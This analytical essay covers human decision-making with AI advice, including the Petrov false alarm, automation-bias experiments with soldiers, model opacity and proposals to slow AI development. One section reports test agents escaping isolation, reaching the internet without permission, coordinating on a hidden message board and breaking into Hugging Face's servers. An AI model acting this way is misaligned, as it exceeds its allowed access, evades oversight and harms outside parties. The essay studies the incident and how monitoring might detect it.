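A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. Suppose that, of 30 minutes, analysts need eight to assess the warning, officers need five to reach the leader and explain it, and the forces need seven to carry out an order. In this invented example, the leader has ten minutes to decide. An AI system that cut the assessment to three minutes would raise this to 15.

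Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would get the extra time. Test accuracy measures a system's average performance, so it can't show whether a particular alarm is one of the system's rare mistakes. AI can also make mistakes that a human observer would easily avoid, and officers can't examine how an opaque system reached its conclusion. Acting on a false alarm could kill millions of people, so someone has to check. If the checks took six minutes in the example, the leader would have nine minutes to decide, one fewer than without the AI.

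This argument is based on known weaknesses of machine learning and includes no measurements of checking time. Officers also have to check warnings from older equipment, so only the additional checking counts against AI. They could do some of it while other officers are reaching the leader. It is therefore unclear whether AI saves time here. Timing crews with and without the system, in exercises that include false alarms, could help answer the question.

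Governments can also extend the deadline. Leaders of a country that relies on land-based missiles may feel they must launch them before an attack destroys them. If the country also has submarines that would survive the attack, its leaders can wait to see whether anything lands and still retaliate. That could give them hours, far more than any improvement in early warning would.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

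Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the warning satellites. His job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board.

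The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. But Petrov thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, since the United States had about a thousand on land alone. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. By his account, the specialists who watched the satellite's pictures saw no missile, although the procedures gave priority to the computer. Ground radar also showed nothing, but this was weak evidence, because radar could not detect missiles below the horizon, so real ones would have appeared only some minutes later.

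Petrov reported a false alarm. He later told interviewers that he had never been sure the alarm was false and had put the odds at about even. No missiles arrived, and investigators found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for launches.

Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single source of data could have led to a nuclear launch. The evidence therefore doesn't support popular accounts that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war, but he did keep a false report from reaching leaders who would have had only minutes to judge it.

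A support tool might have shown him that the chance of an attack was far below 50%. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system would detect 99% of real attacks but gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm would then multiply the odds of an attack by 990 (0.99 / 0.001), to about 1 in 100. Suppose also that 1% of real attacks, but half of false alarms, would show five or fewer missiles. Seeing only five would divide the odds by 50, to about 1 in 5,000. These numbers are invented, and a new system has no reliable false-alarm rate.

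Such a tool could also have compared the warning with data from a different kind of satellite, a kind of cross-check that Soviet engineers later added. But a tool that reprocessed only the same satellite data might have repeated the mistake and presented it more convincingly. It might also have shown only a conclusion ("attack under way, 99%") and left out the small number of missiles, which was Petrov's best reason for doubt.

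Faster software alone would have helped him little. The most informative check was the radar, and a faster computer would not have brought warheads into the radar's field of view any sooner. Reporting a false alarm was also the easier choice to correct, since radar could still have revealed a real attack, though with less time left to respond.

An officer who called every alarm false would also have been right that night, so Petrov's correct call is not evidence that duty officers should simply trust their instincts. His main argument would have led to the wrong conclusion in November 1979, when a training scenario on US warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack. American officers established that the alarm was false by checking satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. Independent evidence resolved the 1979 alarm and would have resolved Petrov's, so a tool that found such evidence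 quickly would help more than one that delivered a faster verdict.

### The pace of AI agents in the Hugging Face attack

Decisions about AI development rarely have to be made within minutes, but AI agents can now do a great deal before their developers notice. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but while looking for ways to pass the test, they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

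OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server. On 26 May, an agent gained internet access it was not supposed to have. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and a way to exchange messages.

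The attack then moved quickly. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's records contain 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, or about one every 25 seconds averaged over five full days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers.

| Interval | Length |
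|---|---|
| First recorded action to full control of an outside test machine | 93 minutes |
| Access to one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator access across several | Under 13 hours |
| Entry into Hugging Face's production systems to Hugging Face cutting off access | About 2 days |
| Same entry to the security alert at OpenAI | 8 days |
| Same entry to OpenAI learning that its agents were responsible | 9 days |
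| First unauthorised internet access to OpenAI learning that its agents were responsible | 55 days |

OpenAI discovered partly by accident that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether it was among the victims. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to have some exposed credentials cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents.

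OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day of the alert, so most of the delay was in detecting the problem. A better tool could have helped a lot, for example by connecting the observations from late May with the trouble in early July. OpenAI says it is investing much more in software that monitors its models' written reasoning. The company improved this software using lessons from the incident, so the fact that the software later found the same behaviour is weak evidence that it would detect a new kind.

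People could not have reviewed an action every 25 seconds, even with a very good summary. But the company could have let software pause a test whenever an agent reached the internet without permission. Delegating this decision makes sense because a needless pause does unusually little harm. It wastes some computing time and staff can reverse it, whereas failing to pause may harm another company. The same reasoning would not justify letting software decide when to resume.

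### Slowing development to gain time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors as his two reasons for slowing down AI development. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that gaining even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time to make models safer. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies coordinate limits on unchecked progress, and that governments seek an international agreement.

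In terms of the three kinds of time, Amodei wants to postpone the deadline. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He argues that current models are powerful enough to study. This fits the release example, in which the month of waiting was valuable only because of the tests. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to use the time to test models more thoroughly and improve researchers' understanding of what happens inside them, among other things. He also wants to give the public more time to debate how people should use AI.

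Anthropic's steps so far are much smaller. In November, Amodei again rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will use it only for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a 60-to-90-day wait for much more capable models.

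Six weeks is about 12% of a year. If every wait delayed all progress by its full length, waits of 60 to 90 days per model generation would add up to a year's delay after about four to six generations, and 14-day waits would do so after about 26. The real delay would be shorter, because other research continues during the waits.

Competition explains much of the gap between the goal and the steps. Diario TI reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are usually a few months apart and sometimes six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company could probably keep most of its position if it waited six weeks, but a delay of one or two years would erase the American lead over China. Amodei's larger goal therefore depends on agreements that others may refuse. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and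 that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Others object that Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. If developers can't make such systems safe within two years, a two-year delay only postpones the harm. Amodei assumes they can. The blogger Zvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why.

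Better tools could replace some of the delay by shortening preparation. Suppose developers and governments need 24 months of work before they can decide responsibly about a dangerous capability. AI could speed up the 16 months of analysis, testing and drafting, but not the eight months of negotiating, passing laws and observing how people misuse released models. Tools that made the first part four times as fast would cut the total to 12 months. If the capability would arrive in 18 months, no delay would be needed. If it would arrive in six, developers and governments would still be at least two months short, however fast the tools were.

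In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan are more hopeful that, with enough preparation, society might manage the risks while AI advances faster than it does today. They still want the US government to develop the ability to slow progress in case that becomes necessary. The AI Futures Project claims that the government could already require a slowdown with little setup, but that preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. A reader replied that no existing law allows this and that passing one would take too long. If the reader is right, people need to prepare the legal powers well before they know whether they will use them.

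Decision-support tools and a slowdown in AI development also depend on each other. Developers need time to test whether a forecasting system is calibrated or a monitor catches new kinds of misbehaviour. AI progress improves these tools but leaves less time to test them. Rivals who agree to slow down need a way to check that everyone is complying. Outside evaluators are supposed to provide that check, but Zvi argues that, to protect their trade secrets, companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

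Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic may extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Ending the delay when the company has learned enough makes more sense than ending it on a fixed date. Outsiders could judge the decision more easily if Anthropic stated in advance which results would allow training to start.

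## When people rely too much or too little on advice

More time helps a commander only if she can tell good recommendations from bad ones. She may show automation bias by trusting the system's advice, or its silence, when she shouldn't. Or she may show algorithm aversion by rejecting a correct recommendation because a machine made it, even if the machine has a better record than she does.

Most of the warnings concern automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that this bias can make decision support weaken the judgement needed to comply with the law. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) objects that legal scholars often assume people will defer to AI recommendations, although few studies have tested this in a military setting, and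 that they overlook algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust algorithmic advice. A few experiments with soldiers and officer cadets now provide some evidence on whether people defer to AI.

### Right and wrong advice

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Appropriate reliance |

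The table leaves out errors of omission. If the AI company's grader fails to flag a harmful transcript, the board has no advice to follow or reject. A single rejection of right advice is weak evidence of aversion, since the person may have had a sensible reason for doubt. How often people reject right advice over many cases is better evidence.

A simple model shows how the two errors combine. Suppose the commander has to say whether each of many buildings holds rockets. The tool is right with probability a, and she would be right without help with probability h. When she is wrong and the tool is right, she switches to its answer with probability c. When she is right and the tool is wrong, she switches with probability w. If their errors are independent,

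joint accuracy = ah + a(1 − h)c + (1 − a)h(1 − w)

The first term covers buildings that she and the tool both judge correctly. The second covers buildings where she is wrong at first but switches to the tool's right answer, and the third covers buildings where she keeps her own right answer although the tool is wrong. When both are wrong, the advice can't help, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer and they have both given it.

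With a = 0.9, h = 0.75, c = 0.5 and w = 0.2, joint accuracy is 0.675 + 0.1125 + 0.06, or about 85%, which is better than the commander alone (75%) but worse than the tool alone (90%). This was also the usual pattern in the meta-analysis of human-AI combinations. To beat the tool while still following wrong advice 20% of the time, she would have to accept right advice in more than 73% of the cases where she was initially wrong.

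She misjudges about 15 out of 100 buildings. Roughly 11 of these errors come from rejecting right advice, 1.5 from following wrong advice, and 2.5 from cases where both she and the advice were wrong. She would therefore gain most by overcoming her aversion to advice, unless following wrong advice does more than 7.5 times as much harm on average as rejecting right advice, which would make automation bias the larger problem. That is possible if wrong advice leads to a strike on a school and a rejected warning leaves one launcher in use.

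The assumption of independent errors is optimistic. If the commander and the tool rely on the same outdated database, they will tend to be wrong in the same cases. In the extreme case where she is wrong whenever the tool is wrong, accuracy falls to 82.5% with the same c, and she cannot be more accurate than the tool, however well she weighs its advice.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

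In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and then offered them advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They report that people in the 2024 study were especially likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested. Automation bias also varied with people's background in AI, in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to be overconfident.

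In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets the researchers contacted took part. The comparison group was the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants identified aircraft by comparing their wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft under time limits of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then saw an adviser's identification and could keep or change their answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst. They randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

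These are the results for AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice, when it was given | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are misleading because they count rounds in which the AI's advice was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds, half of them easy, and received AI advice in 44% of all rounds. This gives about 520 easy rounds with AI advice, so the 516 must include nearly all of them, whether the advice was right or wrong.

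The researchers assigned right and wrong advice equally often, so the cadets received wrong advice in about 258 of these rounds. They followed it in 20, or 8%. Civilians followed it in 143 of about 796 rounds, or 18%. These estimates agree with the last row of the table, which comes from a regression that includes only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and people's background in AI and views of it. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3% for the civilians.

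The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. Cadets who had already identified the aircraft correctly could not switch to the right answer, but apparently still counted as rejecting the advice. Otherwise, the 229 rejections would mean cadets refused almost 90% of the right advice they received.

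A better estimate has to leave out the cases where cadets agreed with the AI from the start. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time. If they did equally well in the easy rounds, they already agreed with about 199 of the 258 right recommendations. They switched to the AI's answer in about 29 of the other 59 cases, which is close to the c of 0.5 in the commander's example. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. But 44% is not the rate at which cadets reject right advice when they disagree with it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but these counts can't support that conclusion.

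The difference in automation bias between cadets and civilians is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may help, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians got only 52% right during practice, hardly better than guessing, so they had more reason to think an adviser might know better. They also took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT and three years before the cadets. In the regression, background in AI did not significantly predict errors, which counts somewhat against knowledge of AI as the explanation.

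A comparison among the cadets is more informative because the researchers randomised it. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, and treated human and AI advisers about the same. The matched civilians hardly responded to the description of the adviser's testing or to whether it was described as human or AI. Paying attention to an adviser's testing is sensible if the description of the testing is true.

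The task may also understate automation bias. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer working from a ranked target list sees the recommendation first. Participants also received no feedback on the advice, so they never experienced a tool that was right for weeks on end. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People may therefore scrutinize a better tool less, and its remaining errors may be harder to catch.

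### Israeli personnel and simulated strikes

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross used a more realistic task and many more military participants in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the Journal of Conflict Resolution. They built a replica of a targeting system that is in real use and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

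Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations. His essay does not give the size of the gap, and a large sample can make even a small gap statistically significant. With 500 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, a gap of about six percentage points would be statistically significant but would do little to protect anyone from a bad recommendation.

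A lower approval rate may be justified, since people should approve fewer of the system's recommendations if it is less reliable than the officers. Approval rates alone can't show whether participants caught the incorrect recommendations.

Shereshevsky writes that the gap between human and AI recommendations disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract is more cautious, stating that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Either way, this is evidence that people's distrust depends partly on the information they are shown.

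Explanations do not necessarily improve decisions. In the commander's example, an explanation helps if it makes her accept right advice more often without making wrong advice equally persuasive. Suppose it raises both c and w by 20 percentage points, to 0.7 and 0.4. With the 90% tool, joint accuracy rises from about 85% to 88%. With a tool that is right only 60% of the time, it falls from 76.5% to 73.5%. The same explanation can therefore help on one battlefield and harm on another where the tool is less accurate, whether or not it accurately describes how the system reached its answer.

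### Australian trainee officers and labels on a screen

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy had to decide whether to shoot. In sessions held in August and September 2024, each participant watched 12 video clips while playing the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. In each clip, a stranger appeared with either a gun or a harmless object (a camera or phone), and the rules allowed participants to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels like those of object-recognition software, some had wrong ones, and others had none.

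The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often participants chose correctly. The object the stranger carried mattered much more. If the model is an ordinary logistic regression, the published estimates imply that in the higher-resolution clips, participants were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. They would then have shot most of the people with cameras, so the labels could have prevented many mistakes, but there is no sign that they did.

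The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the same clips, the 95% confidence interval allows for correct labels having changed a 50% chance of a right decision to anywhere between 40% and 60%. The analysis also estimates the average effect of labels across clips, so a benefit limited to the clips with a camera could be hard to detect.

Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. They had told participants that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People also tend to trust what they see over information from an unfamiliar machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the second limits how far the result applies to other decisions. A gunner watching a video can look for the rifle herself, but the commander in the earlier example cannot see inside the warehouse, and a director cannot read 4,000 transcripts. Ignoring the tool would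 leave the commander or director with much less information.

### How aversion and hasty approval can coexist

People can trust a machine less than a human and still trust it too much, so distrust of AI among soldiers is compatible with Israeli officers' accounts of approving Lavender's suggestions within seconds. Suppose officers approve 95% of human recommendations and 85% of AI recommendations, and 30% of the AI recommendations are wrong. An experiment comparing the two approval rates would find an aversion to AI advice. But even if every AI recommendation the officers rejected was wrong, they would still approve half of the wrong ones.

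Quick approval doesn't always come from trust. Fortune (2024) reported that the officers explained their quick approvals by saying that the list was very long and most people on it were of little importance. If these unverified and disputed accounts are accurate, the officers may have known that the system made mistakes but checked little because their superiors accepted those mistakes.

An article from Georgia Tech (2026) argues that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues also think that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders accepted. Neither explanation makes the strikes less harmful, but both call for a different remedy, because training officers to be more sceptical would do little if their orders already set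 how much doubt to tolerate.

Blame can lead people to rely too little or too much on advice. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. An officer who expects an inquiry into every civilian death may therefore refuse AI recommendations, particularly for strikes with high collateral damage. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people feel less responsible because they can share the blame with the machine or with whoever authorised it. An officer whose superiors count approved targets might welcome that protection. Experiments can't measure either pressure well if participants aren't held accountable for their decisions.

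### The USS Vincennes

Aversion to a system's advice can also kill people. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

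The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the crew's reports differed from what the system recorded. The recordings showed the plane climbing steadily within a commercial air route and sending a type of transponder code that civilian aircraft use. But crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported a descending aircraft and a different code, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought an operator had probably picked up that code from a military aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. They also thought stress and expectation might have led the crew to distort what they saw.

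Aegis supplied correct data on the plane's course and altitude, but the crew had to work out what the plane was. The captain relied largely on what his staff told him and may never have consciously rejected the correct data, so the case is a poor example of distrust in machines. It is a better example of how people under stress can fail to use a machine's correct output because they already expect an attack.

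Trusting the system more would have helped if the crew had checked the recorded altitude. A tool that compared the crew's reports with the sensor data might have helped more, by warning the captain that his staff were describing a descending aircraft while the radar showed it climbing.

### What short experiments leave out

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, but an officer on an eight-hour shift might begin by checking each recommendation and end by approving almost everything. Suppose that by the end of such a shift, the commander in the model switches to the tool's answer 90% of the time when they disagree, whether it is right or wrong. Her accuracy rises from about 85% to 88.5%, because the tool is more accurate than she is. But she now catches fewer than one in ten of the tool's errors, down from six in ten. A force that tracked only accuracy would think she was improving,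 although she had almost stopped working as a safeguard.

Participants in experiments can usually disagree with the tool, but soldiers may have orders to trust it. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could require people to rely on AI more than its accuracy warrants. They regard this as a failure by senior officers rather than automation bias in individuals, and suggest testing it with teams in a laboratory. An experiment could give some teams a neutral instruction and tell others that command has approved the system and expects quick decisions, then compare how many planted errors each group catches.

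The experiments with cadets and trainee officers also tested people one at a time, but several people often review a strike or a release. Suppose that an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander would each catch 40% of the tool's errors. If they judge independently, together they will catch 78% (1 − 0.6³). If the lawyer and the commander defer to the intelligence officer, the group will catch only 40%. Groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement, could cancel the benefit of extra reviewers. An AI recommendation may make this worse if everyone reads it before the discussion, because each person's silence then looks like agreement with the machine.

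Over months or years, people may also lose the ability to judge without help. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, argue this in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They draw on Aristotle's view that practice is how people acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well on it. They conclude that commanders who routinely defer to AI will get worse at moral judgement even if the AI makes good recommendations, and they call this moral deskilling. But they also say that someone who routinely ignores a tool that could improve decisions lacks prudence.

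The argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. It is plausible, because people do get worse at skills they stop using, but commanders can also learn from a good tool, as chess players learn from computers. If commanders do lose skill, their decisions could become much less accurate. Suppose the commander's own accuracy falls from 75% to 60% while everything else in the model stays the same. Joint accuracy then falls from about 85% to 77%, and to 60% if the enemy jams the tool. An armed force could check for this decline by having officers judge some cases without the tool every few months and tracking their scores over several years. Dobos and colleagues add that officers who lose these skills would also lack them in civilian life, where they may have no machine to advise them.

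### Which remedies researchers have tested

The Israeli experiments provide direct evidence that more detailed information can reduce aversion. The West Point experiment shows that cadets consider how well an adviser has been tested, at least when they are told in a single sentence. Both findings concern people's willingness to follow advice, which is easier to change than their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

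Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the commander's case, sending an observer to the warehouse would give her new information, while a paragraph explaining why the tool's output points to rockets would mostly repeat the tool's assessment.

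A general warning that a tool can be wrong may help less than one that names the conditions in which it fails, such as poor light or an unusual camera. Every participant in the Australian study heard that the labels could be wrong, so the study had no unwarned group for comparison. If the warning did cause participants to ignore the labels, it removed the benefit of the correct ones along with the harm of the wrong ones.

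There is much support for training people not to rely too heavily on advice, but little direct evidence that it works. Ringquist and Thompson want military education to include it. The comparison between cadets and civilians is encouraging, but a proper test would assign officers at random to a course and measure their errors some months later. It should also count errors of omission, which the West Point study could not measure because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answers. The simplest way is to set the tool not to flag some real threats and count how many the officers find.

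Armed forces could also measure reliance in exercises by inserting recommendations they know are wrong. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If officers in a unit followed 10 of 50 planted errors, the estimated rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish the unit from one that follows half of them.

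### Reliance among people who decide on AI releases

No published experiment appears to have tested how directors, executives or regulators use AI advice when they decide whether to release a model. The closest evidence is the forecasting experiment described earlier, in which people with national-security experience were more likely than others to ignore good advice from an algorithm. The military experiments are a poor substitute because the cadets had only seconds to decide, while a board has weeks and can ask for more evidence.

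Whether directors like the advice may also affect their reaction more than who gives it. Suppose a board accepts 90% of recommendations to release a model and 50% of recommendations to withhold one, whether or not they are right, and does the opposite of any recommendation it rejects. If a model is unsafe and the tool recommends withholding it 90% of the time, the board will release it 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9). Following the tool every time would reduce this to 10%. The average of the two acceptance rates would look moderate and hide the problem.

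Researchers could study this without waiting for real releases. They could give former directors, safety staff and regulators invented case files in which the tool's advice is sometimes wrong, and tell half the participants that the company would lose its lead if it delayed the release. Some files should contain a harmful transcript that the grader missed. A study might recruit only 40 people, because few have held such jobs, but if each judged ten cases it would yield 400 decisions. Researchers would learn less from these than from 400 decisions by different people, but still far more than is known now.

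## Relying on a system that cannot be inspected

A director who doubts the tool's advice might ask how the tool arrived at it. If the system is opaque, she can't get a dependable answer, and what would help her depends on why it is opaque. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three causes: secrecy by companies or states, users' lack of technical knowledge, and the nature of machine learning itself when used at scale.

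### Causes of opacity and their remedies

Some systems could be explained, but their owners keep them secret. US courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether a person will be arrested again, and its owner keeps the formula private. Rudin (2018) reports in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that three simple rules about a person's age and number of past crimes predict this equally well, so the secrecy does not make the courts' predictions more accurate. The remedy is to disclose how the system works, and an army that has to keep a system classified can still give access to inspectors who promise not to reveal what they learn.

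Disclosure does little to help a commander who can't read code. She needs training, or an engineer who works for her and not for the supplier.

Neither remedy is enough for a large neural network, the kind of program behind language models and most image recognition. Its developers can print out every number that determines its behaviour and still not know why it marked the warehouse. They can replace the network with a simpler model if one works well enough, or test the network thoroughly and rely on the results. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) adds that time can also be an obstacle. If developers retrain a system every few weeks, they may replace a version before anyone has finished reviewing it.

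Suppliers can claim that a system is too mathematically complex to explain when they are actually withholding information about it. Perhaps nobody knows exactly how a network recognises a rocket launcher, but the supplier knows which images it used for training and how often the network failed in tests. A buyer can insist on seeing both.

Human advisers are opaque too. An intelligence officer who distrusts an informant may be unable to say why, and any reasons he gives may be ones he thought of afterwards. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. A machine is easier to examine in one respect, because staff can run it a hundred times on the same case and change one detail each time, whereas an officer would remember his first answer. But people have long experience of how other people go wrong, and colleagues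 often notice when an officer is exhausted or eager to please. People have much less experience with neural networks, which can fail on an image that any person would find easy.

### Explanations and track records

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can understand instead of adding explanations to models they can't. She rejects the common belief that simple models are generally less accurate. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models let the team correct the data and discover false assumptions, and the most accurate models they found were simple.

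An understandable model is also easier to combine with other information. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out. The commander has a similar problem with an informant's report of rockets, because she can't tell whether an opaque tool has already counted it. If she guesses wrong, she will either leave the report out or count it twice.

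Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes when they enter the data. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three factors, about 3% would.

The best-known reply, from medical ethics, is that a reliable record is enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons had a clear explanation for why removing as much tissue as possible should stop breast cancer from returning, but trials later showed that the explanation was wrong. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because its staff can understand it will harm some patients for no good reason.

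However, the record has to be for the same task. In a well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was correct, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital could have used the prediction to identify patients likely to die despite the usual treatment, but using it to decide who could go home might have killed patients with asthma.

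Rudin has the better argument for decisions based on a few well-defined facts, because a simple model loses little or no accuracy. The case for relying on a system's track record is stronger for recognising vehicles in drone video. Rudin acknowledges that complex networks perform much better on images, though she thinks designers can make them partly understandable without losing accuracy. Developers can also test image recognition on thousands of examples.

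Neither argument helps the board much with an unprecedented release. The tool has no adequate track record, because building one would take hundreds of comparable releases. A simple model also has to learn from past cases, and a rule based on twenty releases would be easy to read but unreliable. An explanation can still be useful if it replaces an uncheckable verdict with several claims that someone can check. If the tool recommends release because the model refused every request for help with a cyberattack, engineers can repeat some of the requests. Petrov did something similar in 1983 when he doubted the alarm because it showed only five missiles.

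The tool's verdict deserves less weight than its test results suggest. Suppose the tool gave the right verdict on 90% of both safe and unsafe models in tests. Before seeing its verdict on a new model, the directors put the chance of harm at 5%, and they should release the model only if that chance is below about 2%. If the tool is as accurate on the new model as it was in the tests, a verdict of "safe" divides the odds of harm by nine (0.9 / 0.1). This lowers the chance of harm to 0.6%, so they should release the model. But if there is an even chance that the tool is no better than a coin toss on a model this unusual, the same verdict divides the odds by only 2.3 (0.7 / 0.3). The chance of harm then falls to 2.2%, which is too high for release.

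### Why a plausible explanation may be false

Developers often explain an opaque system by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that this explanation can't be completely faithful to the system, because if it were, nobody would need the system. An explanation that agrees with the system 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

Even an explanation that predicts every output correctly can be wrong about the cause. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can produce similar outputs to one that doesn't. COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, but outsiders can't easily check because the formula is secret.

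The same thing could happen with the warehouse. Suppose the tool reacts to trucks that arrive at night, but the explanation cites guards at the gate. If rocket stores in the training data usually had both, the explanation will look right in almost every test. It will mislead the commander if the tool flags a bakery, which has trucks at night but no guards. She would think the tool had found some other sign of rockets, when it had reacted only to the trucks.

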